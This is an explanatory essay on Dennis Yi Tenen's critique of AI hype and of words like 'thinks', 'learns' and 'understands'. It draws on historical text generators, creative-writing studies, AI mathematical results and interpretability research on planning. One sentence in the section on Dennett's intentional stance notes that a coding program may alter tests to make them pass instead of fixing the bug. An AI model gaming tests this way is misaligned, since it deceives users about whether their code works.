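# Dennis Yi Tenen's critique of AI hype and anthropomorphic language

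## Who is Dennis Yi Tenen, and why does he call AI hype a fallacy?

Dennis Yi Tenen is a literary scholar at Columbia University and a former Microsoft software engineer. He studies the tools people write with, from medieval charts for composing text to the autocomplete on a phone. His best-known book, *Literary Theory for Robots* (2024), is a short history of how computers came to produce prose. In the book and in related essays and interviews, he criticises AI hype, meaning hopeful or fearful claims that credit artificial intelligence with more intelligence, novelty or independence than the evidence supports. He also objects to anthropomorphic language, words such as "thinks", "wants" or "understands" that describe a machine as if it were a person. Both criticisms rest on his view that people know and think very little on their own.

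### Career and books

Tenen told Publishers Weekly (2023) that he started out in the early 1990s at a small Michigan press that made books for cardiologists, and that Microsoft hired him to build websites after he graduated in comparative literature. He later earned a doctorate at Harvard. His Columbia University faculty profile, *Dennis Yi Tenen*, lists him as an associate professor of English and comparative literature and co-director of the Narrative Intelligence Lab.

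His books tend to begin with something that puzzled him as he wrote. While using Microsoft Word, he noticed that he did not really understand how the text on his screen worked, which led to *Plain Text: The Poetics of Computation* (2017). *Literary Theory for Robots* began when Gmail started finishing his messages, as he explained in Harvard Gazette's *How I learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2024). Tenen's website once gave 2024 as the expected date for a third book, *Author Function*, but Ohio State's *Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), the notice for a lecture he gave that December, still listed it as forthcoming from the University of Chicago Press, and his Columbia profile lists it as under contract. An extract he has put online contains his most compact statement of the case against hype.

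Tenen does not oppose the technology. In autumn 2025 he and Nicole Wallack, who directs Columbia's undergraduate writing programme, taught an experimental course called Writing AI. In one exercise, described in Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?* (2026), students had chatbots analyse their prose style and then tried to get a stodgy academic passage rewritten in that style, which often took dozens of prompts. Tenen's advice was to have strong fundamentals and "use the tools surgically". metaLAB's *Narrative Intelligence* announces a talk on his newer research, in which he has language models converse with one another to study how they persuade.

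### What a language model is

A language model is a program that engineers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which run to billions in larger models. During training, the program reads some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. An algorithm compares this prediction with the word that did follow and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions, the program assigns a high probability to "mat" after "the cat sat on the", and it can also continue a legal contract or a sonnet passably. To generate text, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Companies then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence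 in Chatbots* (2026) notes that scientists long regarded these systems as mere text predictors, and that newer ones also go through trial-and-error training, in which successful attempts shape later behaviour. When Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that text AI is complicated mathematics with "great predictive power", he described the first stage of training well but left out this further training.

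### The argument against unaided intelligence

Much of the hype about AI, Tenen writes in *Author Function*, "promotes a pernicious theoretical fallacy". He means a false assumption that people accept along with the phrase "artificial intelligence". Calling one kind of intelligence artificial suggests that there is another, natural kind that works without artifice. Artifice is his word for the skills, tools and techniques that people think with, and in his view no intellect exists without them.

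Tenen uses himself as an example. He has a rough idea of what planets are, but if pressed on a detail he will consult a reference book. He knows most of what he knows in the sense that he can search for it, retrieve it and work with it. He told Gurung (2025), who interviewed him for the magazine *Public Seminar*, that he uses his phone to find square roots because he cannot work them out by hand, and that he believes in electrons because somebody told him about them.

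Tenen's favourite comparison is the dictionary. In *Team Human interview with Dennis Yi Tenen*, a partial transcript of Douglas Rushkoff's podcast, he pointed out that it took thousands of people several centuries to make looking up a word easy for anyone. Readers readily credit a dictionary's cleverness to the people who compiled it, not to the book. They lose sight of this with a chatbot, though in his view it also condenses other people's work.

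In the extract from *Literary Theory for Robots* that TIME published in February 2024, Tenen extends the point from knowing to thinking. He asks whether natural intelligence covers only what a person thinks silently and alone, or also what they think with a notebook, or after calling a friend, visiting the library or conversing with a machine. He finds none of these boundaries convincing and concludes that "Intelligence demands artifice." By his account, "artifice" comes from Latin words for skilled work and making, and Webster's defines intelligence as the skilled use of reason, so "artificial intelligence" means little more than reason plus skill.

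This is why he regards "Can machines think: yes or no?" as a badly formed question. It looks for a fixed property, and he holds that intelligence has never been one. Not long ago a person could seem smart by memorising obscure facts; now that databases hold the facts, good search habits count for more. He would sooner ask how machines think, how people think with them, and how that changes what thinking means. (He has a separate objection to saying that a machine "understands", which concerns the word's human origin.)

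The observation about people is hard to dispute. It belongs to a larger idea, distributed cognition. In a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2024), Tenen summarises this as the idea that people think with bodies, tools, texts, surroundings and one another. In a modest version of the idea, people depend on tools and on other people for most of what they know. In a more ambitious version, the tools are part of the thinking, and no line separates a mind from its equipment. The planets example supports only the modest version, because the person looking up the mass of Saturn, not the encyclopedia, has to know what to look for, read the entry and notice if the figure is absurd.

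Tenen's wording is often more careful than his slogans. In *Author Function* he allows for "our natural capacities" and says that people *usually* think with assistance. In *The Collective Mind*, an interview about education from early 2026, he defined intelligence as a natural ability to learn and adapt, "supplemented by collective and instrumental capacity". Because his definition includes a natural ability, a reader can reasonably ask how much of a comparable ability a machine has when nobody is helping it. The yes-or-no question may well be badly formed, but this question of degree still makes sense.

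Tenen's argument from etymology seems even weaker. In ordinary English, "artificial" contrasts with what grew or evolved, so someone can call a system artificially intelligent, meaning that engineers built it, without assuming that humans think unaided by notebooks. His point about the dictionary supports his case better than the etymology does, because it identifies an actual inconsistency in how people give credit.

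### Whom he is criticising

Tenen told Gurung that frustration "with people assigning AI agency" drew him to the history of AI. Agency is the capacity to act and to be held responsible for acting, and he thinks that anyone who examines how AI works will find something that teams of humans built. In his book, as quoted by Shepherd Express, he predicts that the present excitement will subside, diminished by the frenzy of "its grifters and soothsayers", and that what remains "will be more modest and more significant". He gives no date for this and no measure of what would count as modest.

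Jennifer Szalai reports in her *New York Times* review, *How robots learned to write so well*, that Dennis Yi Tenen thinks the utopians who expect robots to save humanity and the doomsayers who expect them to destroy it are equally mistaken. When Eve Glasberg asked him in *Don’t Worry, AI Isn’t Taking Over the World* (2024) whether the worry about AI was excessive, he replied that people often use "AI" as a synonym for technology in general, and that he worried about technology taking over the world "not really and all the time."

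In these texts, Tenen does not name anyone he accuses of exaggerating. He uses Microsoft's writing assistant and Facebook's content filters as examples of how automated tools work, without accusing either company of hype. The remark about myths told in Silicon Valley, which is sometimes associated with him, comes from the episode description on Team Human's *Dennis Yi Tenen*. Even when Gurung put to him a prediction attributed to Bill Gates, that AI will completely replace humans within ten years, he answered with the history of the eight-hour day and did not criticize Gates. Readers could compare a named person's predictions with what happened, but Tenen's charge of exaggeration is much harder to check when he doesn't say who made the predictions.

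### The toaster and the gearbox

If intelligence always includes artifice, does every artifice include some intelligence? A toaster, for example, holds a little of its designers' skill and browns bread unattended. Tenen gives similar examples in the TIME extract, where he finds a potential for "creativity and collaboration" in the circuits of smart light bulbs and refrigerators. In a very hostile review for Open Letters Review, *Literary Theory for Robots by Dennis Yi Tenen*, Steve Donoghue complains that Tenen keeps calling printed books "smart" technology when they are nothing of the kind.

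The complaint matters because a definition has to exclude something. If anything in which people have stored some skill counts as intelligent, then toasters, dictionaries and chatbots all qualify, and the word "intelligent" no longer helps anyone decide which of them are impressive or should be regulated.

In a line Szalai quotes from the book, Tenen places intelligence on a spectrum "ranging from 'partial assistance' to 'full automation'". His example is the automatic gearbox, which must have astonished drivers in the 1960s who were used to changing gear by hand. It took over decisions that the driver used to make, such as when to shift down on a hill or send less power to the wheels in bad weather, and it made stalling impossible. On Tenen's account it was artificially intelligent, though nobody called it that, and American drivers now think nothing of it. Writing tools in *Author Function*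 follow the same progression, from spell checkers and sentence completers that assist a writer to programs that *seem* to write with no immediate human input.

So a toaster and a chatbot can both be on the scale and still be far apart, but the scale may put them in the wrong order. It ranks machines by how much of a job they take over from a person. A toaster takes over all of it once somebody has pushed the lever, while a chatbot that a novelist consults about one paragraph gives only partial assistance. By this measure the toaster is more intelligent, which cannot be what Tenen wants.

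The chatbot stands out for its range. The same model can translate a letter, find the bug in a program and summarise a lease, though nobody built a separate mechanism for each. A scale that captured this range would have to measure how many kinds of task a machine can do, how hard they are and how little help it needs. Even then, a single ranking might mislead. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes current systems as excellent on some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. A system's skill at one task is therefore not a fair guide to its skill at related tasks, though in people it often is.

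The gearbox is also an imperfect comparison because a mechanic can open one and point to the parts that make it shift down, which engineers designed for that purpose. In a language model, a training process sets billions of numbers, and no engineer chooses them individually. Tenen is right that people built the whole apparatus, but that doesn't mean they can explain its behaviour the way a mechanic explains a gearbox. Drivers' calm about gearboxes is a poor reason to be calm about language models.

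Tenen's argument about artifice describes how people think with tools, and it doesn't establish what machines can do. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* starts from nearly the same premise as Tenen, that intelligence is fundamentally social, but concludes that AI is already broadly capable and that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, may already exist. Choosing between that conclusion and Tenen's more modest one requires evidence about performance, and there is now a good deal of it. In 2026, Nautilus reports, a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had stood for sixty years. Tenen could fairly describe this as a person thinking with a tool, but the main logical step came from the model, and leading mathematicians verified it.

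His argument even partly supports people who rate AI highly. If relying on centuries of other people's work does not make Tenen less intelligent when he answers a question about the planets, then a language model's reliance on human writing is not, by itself, a reason to rate it lower. But the argument weakens the idea of a machine intelligence that does not depend on human work.

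## Does AI write or discover anything new?

Tenen argues that machine-written text is less new than it looks, because people have generated text by mechanical procedures for centuries and human authors also rely on templates, which are reusable patterns such as stock plots, form letters and verse forms. A program's use of templates is therefore evidence of neither genius nor fraud. On discovery, he holds that AI is a faster way to reach what people already know, a claim that looks much less plausible now than when he made it.

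### Letters, slats and plot wheels

Tenen's history starts with the zairajah, a paper device that medieval North African diviners used to get a rhymed answer to any question. The historian Ibn Khaldun described it in 1377, in such dense detail that two modern translators admitted they could not follow the steps. Link (2010) worked out most of the steps in *Scrambling T-R-U-T-H*, using methods from codebreaking.

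The zairajah had three parts: a circular chart of the zodiac with letters and numerals along twelve lines, a grid of about 7,000 squares containing more letters and numerals, and a verse that served as a key for converting letters to numbers and back. Around 1370 a shaikh named al-Marjani demonstrated it to Ibn Khaldun. They asked it whether the zairajah was a recent science or an ancient one. Al-Marjani used the rising sign of the zodiac to find where on the chart to copy letters from. He then went through twelve rounds of looking up, adding, doubling and converting, plus three closing steps, and wrote down the resulting letters. He split these into two halves and alternated letters from each. The result reads as Arabic verse. It begins "The Holy Spirit will depart, its secret having been brought forth" and goes on to name Idris, a sage of the very distant past. The answer was therefore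 "ancient", and according to one manuscript, Ibn Khaldun danced on his terrace.

Link points out that substitution, shuffling and simple sums don't yield intelligible language, let alone rhyme, so the skill in producing the verse must lie in the tables and the key verse. The Arabic script also helped. Like Hebrew, it mostly leaves out vowels, so many random orderings of letters can pass for words. The wording of the question may hardly have mattered, since it seems to have entered the procedure mainly through the number of its letters. If so, the device could handle only 3,240 distinct situations, and it may have picked one of about 3,000 ready-made answers. Link finds it hard to believe that anyone would build something so elaborate for that purpose, and leaves the matter open. The wording clearly matters to a chatbot's output, since changing one word of a request can change the whole reply.

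In the seventeenth century the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher designed the Mathematical Organ, a box of wooden slats. The slats for music carried short phrases that could be combined in a vast number of ways, so a person with no training could set a hymn in four-part harmony. Publishers Weekly's 2023 review of Tenen's *Literary Theory for Robots* quotes the book as crediting the box with the power to "compose music, write poetry... and even do advanced math". The claim about poetry may be overstated, since a 1668 book by Kircher's pupil Gaspar Schott describes nine groups of slats, for such things as arithmetic, sundials and ciphers, and none of them is for composing verse. The poet Quirinus Kuhlmann objected that the box's users would parrot information without gaining real knowledge, a complaint that many teachers now make about chatbots.

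American pulp writers wanted plots quickly. William Wallace Cook, who according to The Marginalian (2012) once wrote 54 novels in a year, published *Plotto* in 1928, a manual containing almost 2,000 numbered and cross-referenced plot fragments. In one that WNIJ (2012) describes, a detective has arrested a woman criminal, who tries to escape "by artful strategy". Cook lists two fragments that could come before it and three that could follow, including one in which the detective catches her again and falls in love. The writer chooses a sequence of fragments and then has to write the book.

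Wycliffe Hill's Plot Genie, a rival product of the 1930s, left more to chance. Columbia University Libraries explain that the user picked a random number for each ingredient, such as the locale or the "love obstacle", and looked it up in an index. Hill also sold a paper wheel for picking the numbers. One version had three lists of 180 items, for murder victims, crime scenes and clues, which alone give 180 × 180 × 180, or about 5.8 million, combinations. In March 1931, a magazine claimed in a passage reprinted by Gizmodo that Hill's Plot Robot "thinks, has a soul of a kind", and could build millions of plots, "no two alike". Slate's *The King of All Formulas* (2009) describes the robot as a machine with whirring gears, while The Marginalian says it was a cardboard wheel. Since random choices from lists could produce millions of plots without any thought, the magazine's claim is a strong early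 example of the AI hype Tenen criticizes.

However, Tenen overstates the connection between these devices. He told Gurung that zairajah charts "were used to create pulp fiction in the 1920s". Link traces the zairajah's influence to medieval theology and Renaissance ciphers, and nothing in the accounts of Cook and Hill suggests that either had seen a zairajah. Tenen also said that the pulp charts were "quite similar" to the medieval circles, and it is probably fairer to judge him by this weaker claim.

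### Resemblance or descent?

Reviewers noticed the looseness. One reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, called it peculiar that Tenen does not draw "direct lineages", such as one from Noah Webster's dictionary to auto-correct, and instead assembles a "dollhouse" of obscure literary robots. Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English and digital studies at the University of Maryland, granted that the book tells a great story but asked, "is it the history that will matter in the end?" Picciano quotes his review at length in *The Ghost Writer in the Machine*.

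Tenen in effect replied in the 2025 interview with Gurung, where he said that the talk of magic and machines is "not just an analogy" and that "there is a lineage". He said it runs from divination through medieval rhetoric to pulp fiction, Broadway and television, and then into the first computers, because researchers in the late 1950s and early 1960s began by putting the paper machines into code.

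Parts of this chain hold up well. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan missionary born in 1232, built rotating letter disks to generate religious propositions, and he was trying to convert Muslims among whom the zairajah was popular. Link lists several close parallels between the zairajah and Llull's disks. In 1467 Leon Battista Alberti used similar disks to make ciphers. Computer scientists have also put a paper machine into code. *Plotter*, a 2015 paper by Eger, Potts and colleagues, describes a program that assembles plots from Cook's fragments. But that was half a century after the period Tenen has in mind, and language models don't work from a list of fragments with rules for joining them.

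Kirschenbaum's question would remain even if every historical link were secure. Chemistry descends partly from alchemy, but nobody judges a new compound by that. Knowing a technology's history can make it less mysterious, which is much of what Tenen wants from that history, but it can't show how much the latest version is able to do.

### Markov counts Pushkin's vowels

Tenen's final chapter, as Szalai notes, is about the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, whose work is the most direct ancestor of the language model in the book. In 1913 Markov took 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse, and sorted them into vowels and consonants. About 43% were vowels. If each letter were independent of the one before it, the letter after a vowel would also be a vowel about 43% of the time. Markov found that it was a vowel only about 13% of the time, while the letter after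 a consonant was a vowel about 66% of the time.

These figures are consistent. Vowels that follow vowels make up 0.43 × 0.13 of all letters, and vowels that follow consonants make up 0.57 × 0.66. The sum is about 0.43, the overall share of vowels.

Suppose someone has to guess whether each letter in Pushkin's text is a vowel or a consonant. Without seeing any of the text, the best strategy is to always guess "consonant", which is right 57% of the time. If the player can see the previous letter, guessing "consonant" after a vowel is right 87% of the time, and guessing "vowel" after a consonant is right 66% of the time. Seeing one letter therefore raises the player's overall accuracy from 57% to about 75% (0.43 × 0.87 + 0.57 × 0.66).

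Next-word prediction in a language model has the same basic form but uses far more context than one letter. Markov wanted to show that a standard law of probability still holds when events depend on one another, not to generate text. But in 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon used such statistics to generate strings of words that look a little like English, so in this case there is a direct lineage, which Tenen's reviewer missed.

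Markov's method cannot deal with text that nobody has written before. He could count vowel pairs because there were thousands of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible runs of twenty words, and almost none of them has ever occurred, so a table of counts would be nearly empty. Training a neural network adjusts numbers that all sequences share, rather than a separate entry for each one, so the network can give sensible probabilities for how an entirely new paragraph will continue. The Markov example therefore supports Tenen's account of AI's ancestry but slightly weakens his case on novelty, because the main advance since Markov is in handling new text.

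This kind of newness is easy to achieve. Hill's wheel also produced plots that nobody had seen before. In a passage Szalai quotes, Tenen writes that generated text can be grammatical but "might not always make *sense* sense".

### Perry Mason and the new average

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that templates are "the shameful little secret of authorship". His favourite example is Perry Mason, the fictional defence lawyer, who appeared in sixty or seventy novels before and during a long run on television. Tenen told Gurung that their author wrote them "through algorithms".

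The author was Erle Stanley Gardner, and his working notes largely support Tenen's account. Gardner said he had learned a great deal from *Plotto*. He also experimented with a plot wheel, but according to Bordwell's *Overbooked* (2011), he grew dissatisfied with such devices and developed his own formulas. One was a checklist for characters, who needed a strength, a likeable or humorous weakness, some prejudices and a problem. Another, the "three-ring circus", linked three conventional situations. He planned his mysteries from the murderer's side, because working from the detective's made them contrived. His secretaries kept track of the characters and situations he had already used so that he would not repeat himself.

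Gardner used templates, but he also rejected some, invented others and paid people to guard against the sameness that templates bring. Tenen allows for this. In Publishers Weekly's *Automating Intelligence* (2023), he said that a writer who simply follows *Save the Cat*, a popular screenwriting manual, will produce something poor, and has to learn "to transcend the tool". Tenen's comparison doesn't settle whether a person must always do the transcending, since *Plotto* could not revise its own rules, while a language model can at least draft, criticise and replace an outline when asked.

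In 2024, Tenen was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on writers. He told the Harvard Gazette that two centuries ago, a person could earn a living by reading aloud, and that mass literacy devalued that skill but left people better off. Likewise, he said, "if AI represents a new average, the bar is always rising", because human talent rises above the average.

By early 2026, Tenen was also worried that automated writing could drift toward "statistical averages". In *The Collective Mind*, he compares culture to building. Nobody wants an architect to start from scratch every time, but mass-produced buildings come to resemble one another. Similarly, Italian and American music could lose some of what sets them apart if they are pooled in one system. He proposes teaching literature as a set of distinct histories and exposing students to writers with a strong style. He is not entirely pessimistic,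 since tastes still differ.

The two positions are compatible, because an average can rise while the variety around it shrinks. But this means the rising bar does not address the flattening, since a few outstanding novelists would not make everyone else's prose less uniform.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduate-trained creative writers and three leading AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 means no preference, and lower numbers favour the human). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual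 authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages from prompting alone as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

These results complicate the idea that AI represents an average. The prompted models did behave like an average, and talented people did better. But the specially trained models beat talented people at a task those people had studied for. They did this by becoming less generic, which suggests that flattening depends heavily on how companies train and sell these systems and isn't built into the technique. However, the contest tested imitation. Every passage, human or machine, followed a style that somebody else had invented, and 450 words is too short to test a plot. Tenen could reasonably say that the models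 succeeded by following templates.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim, Muresan and colleagues, 2025) compares a common measure of originality with expert judgement. Researchers often measure a text's novelty by how many of its short word sequences are absent from a large body of earlier writing. In this study, 26 expert writers closely read human and AI passages and made 7,542 judgements about whether expressions were original and made sense in context. Novel wording was somewhat associated with creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter were not judged creative. In text from openly available models, more novel wording tended to fit its context less well, which was not the case in the human texts. In a smaller test, leading commercial models were less likely than people to produce creative expressions.

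That is decent support for Tenen's scepticism about machine originality, at least for the models of 2025. It also rules out the "no two alike" standard that made the Plot Robot look so impressive. But the gap may not be permanent, because newer models have since appeared and the other study found that additional training could completely reverse the experts' verdict.

### A library that did not hold the answer

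Tenen's claim about discovery is easier to test. He told Gurung in 2025 that AI is "an interface to the library archive on which it was trained". When it summarises a topic, he said, it returns the scientific consensus, which people reached by working together over a long time. He had made an earlier version of this point to Glasberg, describing how the distance to a fact has shrunk. Finding one once took a journey to an archive, then the printing press put an encyclopedia in the home, and later the search engine put the information at people's fingertips. This is a fair description of what happens when someone asks a chatbot what doctors know about sleep, except that a language model composes its answer instead of looking it up, so it can get the consensus wrong.

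But the amateur Liam Price solved a sixty-year-old mathematical problem with ChatGPT, and Nautilus reported that the main logical step came from the model. A perfect interface to every library on Earth would have shown that nobody had solved the problem.

Tenen could still defend much of his critique, since calling the solution the machine's achievement alone leaves out most of its history. People posed the problem and built the mathematics around it, and the model learned that mathematics from human writing. Price chose to give the model the problem, and mathematicians checked the answer.

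But if the main step came from the model, it did more than supply references for a person's new idea. Tenen also can't call the solution "consensus", because there was no agreed solution to return. The solution was in a sense implicit in mathematics that people had already written down, as every theorem is implicit in its axioms. If Tenen argued that this made it no discovery, he would also have to say that no mathematician has ever discovered anything.

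Mathematics is admittedly a favourable case. Tenen argues that text generators have always faced a problem of "external validation", since nothing in the procedure guarantees that the output is true or sensible. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but historians and novelists have no similar test, so Price's result is weaker evidence of whether AI can find something new in fields where only experience or human judgement can check the result. In *The Collective Mind*, Tenen places scientific discovery at the frontier of "what we collectively do not know". By that definition, the solution to Price's problem was a discovery, and the model did a large part of the work.

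## What is wrong with saying that a machine thinks, learns or understands?

Tenen's objection to saying that a machine "thinks" or "learns" is partly about grammar. A sentence needs a subject, so people use "the phone" or "the AI" in place of a long list of engineers, researchers and techniques. Then they start to treat the phone or the AI as having done the work. In a passage that Szalai quotes from *Literary Theory for Robots*, Tenen calls this a "cognitive-linguistic shortcut".

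### The phone that completes messages

Tenen's example is the sentence "The phone completes my messages." He expands it to make the subject an engineering team that wrote the autocompletion software, drawing on a dozen research papers.

Saying that a phone "suggests" the word "minutes" after someone types "see you in ten" leaves out the people behind the suggestion. Researchers published methods for predicting the next word. Engineers turned those methods into a program and decided when it should offer a suggestion. A great many strangers wrote the text that the program's probabilities come from.

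However, Tenen's long version also simplifies. In it, the team "completes" the message, but the engineers finished their work long ago and don't know that the message exists. It would be more accurate to say that engineers wrote a program that completes messages.

In another example, Tenen told Publishers Weekly that "AI learned how to write a poem" obscures a process that is "part creative, part political". He would ask which people, companies and governments took part. The verb "learned" is also a problem because it suggests what a child does at school. In a passage that brettworks quotes, Tenen explains that a machine's "learning" is statistical analysis of very large datasets, without the play or feeling of accomplishment that usually go with human learning.

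Engineers often use "learning" in a narrow technical sense, so the word isn't false when they use it among themselves. It misleads when a reader takes it in the everyday sense. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They argue that terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" combine a narrow technical definition with a much broader human association. Tenen uses the shorthand himself, telling Glasberg that he had wondered how phones "learn to complete our sentences so well".

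Computer scientists have had a similar worry for half a century. In 1976 Drew McDermott warned about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope the parts of a program do. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". Melanie Mitchell, who quotes him in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), adds that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. A high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". McDermott and Mitchell mainly worry that such words exaggerate what a program can do, and Tenen adds the objection that they leave people out.

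### Does a forecast understand the weather?

When the Harvard Gazette asked why it is a problem to say that AI "understands", Tenen compared it to weather forecasting. On whether a weather model understands weather, he said, "I guess, kind of, maybe, metaphorically?" He thinks that text AI similarly predicts very well, and that understanding is "just a human concept".

The comparison works because hardly anyone thinks a weather model has a mind. It can correctly predict rain on Thursday, and nobody concludes that it knows what rain is, so accurate prediction is not enough for understanding.

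But a weather model produces figures for temperature, pressure and the like, while a chatbot produces explanations. A student can ask a chatbot why one side of a mountain gets more rain, have it apply the explanation to an unfamiliar island, and ask it to find the mistake in a wrong answer. Teachers use tasks like these to judge whether a student understands something. A chatbot might do well on them for different reasons than a student would, but a weather model can't attempt them, so the comparison doesn't settle whether chatbots understand.

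### A replacement vocabulary

The table applies Tenen's approach to five common phrases. The first rewording is a corrected version of his own. The fourth is Mitchell's, as reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The other three follow Tenen's method, but he did not write them.

| Common phrase | Rewording | What it reveals | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The phone completes my messages" | Engineers used published research to write a program that completes my messages | The engineers and researchers | Brevity |
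| "AI learned how to write a poem" | A company's engineers ran a training process on people's writing until the program could produce verse | The writers, the engineers and the company | That nobody wrote rules for verse into the program |
| "The model understands the weather" | The model predicts the weather accurately | What forecasters have actually checked | Very little |
| "The AI system knows the answer" | The system's output contains the answer | That the evidence is an output | The difference between a reliable answer and a lucky guess |
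| "Claude solved the invariant subspace problem" | A Claude model found a counterexample, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it | The people who checked the work | The earlier mathematics is still missing |

The last row is a test that Tenen did not set. An operator is a linear rule for moving every point of a space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, known as a Hilbert space, maps some smaller subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases. On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a paper under the name of its model Claude describing an operator that does not, so the answer is no.

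The press presented Claude as the hero. Antipov (2026) credits Claude with proposing the solution in his headline for *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"). Kowal's (2026) article is titled *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* ("Claude challenges mathematics").

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) gives a fuller account of who did what. It credits an internal Claude research model with the paper and with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors then rebuilt the Lean proof, and it passed three separate proof checkers. A complete list in Tenen's style would also include the programmers who wrote those checkers, the contributors to Lean's library of mathematics,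 and the mathematicians who posed the problem and had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces.

That improves on the headlines. But a writer who followed Tenen's advice mechanically might replace "Claude" with "Anthropic's researchers", which would wrongly credit them with an argument they only checked. The best sentence names the people and keeps the model as the subject of "found".

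"Found" is also a fairly modest verb, since people say that a metal detector finds coins. Anthropic went much further in an August 2026 post about an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, crediting a key step to "the courage to treat the entire space". It also reported that the model needed two sessions and 31 million tokens (pieces of text) of output. It is hard to say what would count as evidence of courage, whereas a reader can check the number of tokens.

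### "By analogy only"

Tenen makes a stronger claim in the book, where he writes that a machine "thinks, talks, explains, understands, writes, feels, etc., by analogy only", a line that Szalai quotes.

Tenen objects to these words partly because they come from human experience. But a word's origin doesn't fix what it can apply to later. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and nobody now thinks that a laptop computes only by analogy. He also objects because the mechanisms differ. Shepherd Express quotes him as writing that people "certainly do not produce language in our minds by statistical probabilities". "Certainly" is too strong, because people do use probability in language. Readers slow down at improbable words, for instance. A difference in mechanism also doesn't always matter, since a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both add, even though they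 do it by different mechanisms.

The verbs on Tenen's list also need different kinds of evidence, so a single verdict on all of them is bound to be wrong about some. Saying that a machine feels something means that it has experiences, which is very hard to establish, while saying that it writes may only mean that it produces text.

Researchers have directly tested whether a language model "plans", a word that isn't on the list. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A program that only picks a likely next word might not select a rhyme until the end of the line. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude had selected "rabbit" earlier.

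The researchers used a method that breaks the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to become active for a recognisable idea or word. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. They repeated the test on 25 poems, and in about 70% of cases the model ended its line with the word they had inserted. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

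If planning means settling on a later goal and choosing earlier steps to suit it, then "the model planned the rhyme" is a literal description, at least for the poems where the features appeared. The model represented the line's last word before starting the line, and changing that representation changed the words leading up to it. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model wanted a rabbit in its poem or was aware of choosing one. Anyone who thinks planning also requires desire or awareness should still call the phrase a metaphor.

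McDermott wrote that a researcher who uses such a name is begging the question "until proven innocent", and an experiment of this kind is one way to prove innocence. Such an experiment also suits Tenen's preference for asking *how* machines think, though the answer is less metaphorical than he expected.

### Mental words as a way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more general defence of such words. He argued that we can predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would be sensible for it to do, a strategy he called the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended bishop by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the bishop. Dennett argued that when this strategy works reliably, the beliefs and goals describe a real pattern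 in the behaviour, even if no part of the machine can be singled out as a belief.

This gives a better reason than Tenen's for treating weather models and chatbots differently. Nobody predicts a weather model's output by asking what it wants. But assuming that a program that writes software is trying to make the tests pass helps a user foresee that it may alter the tests instead of fixing the bug. The statement "Engineers built a statistical system from other people's code" is true, but it doesn't help the user foresee that.

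The intentional stance can also mislead, because a model's abilities are uneven and a user who imagines a human expert will sometimes wrongly predict what it will do. Mental words are useful for describing a machine to the extent that people have checked the predictions that follow from them.

None of this answers Tenen's complaint that such language leaves out the people involved. But a writer can say that a model planned a rhyme and name the company that built it in the next sentence.

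### Does the wording change what readers think?

Tenen assumes that the shorthand affects how people see AI. Researchers have measured how common such language is and, separately, whether it has that effect.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hid the name of the technology in each sentence and had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They applied this to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers and nearly 14,000 news headlines about such papers. Wording that treats technology as human had increased in the abstracts since 2007. It was more common in the headlines, but had not significantly increased there.

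Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extended the count. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of computer science abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 34% to 40%, and it reached 48% for papers about language models. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to keep using human comparisons, which have often been productive, but also to develop other approaches.

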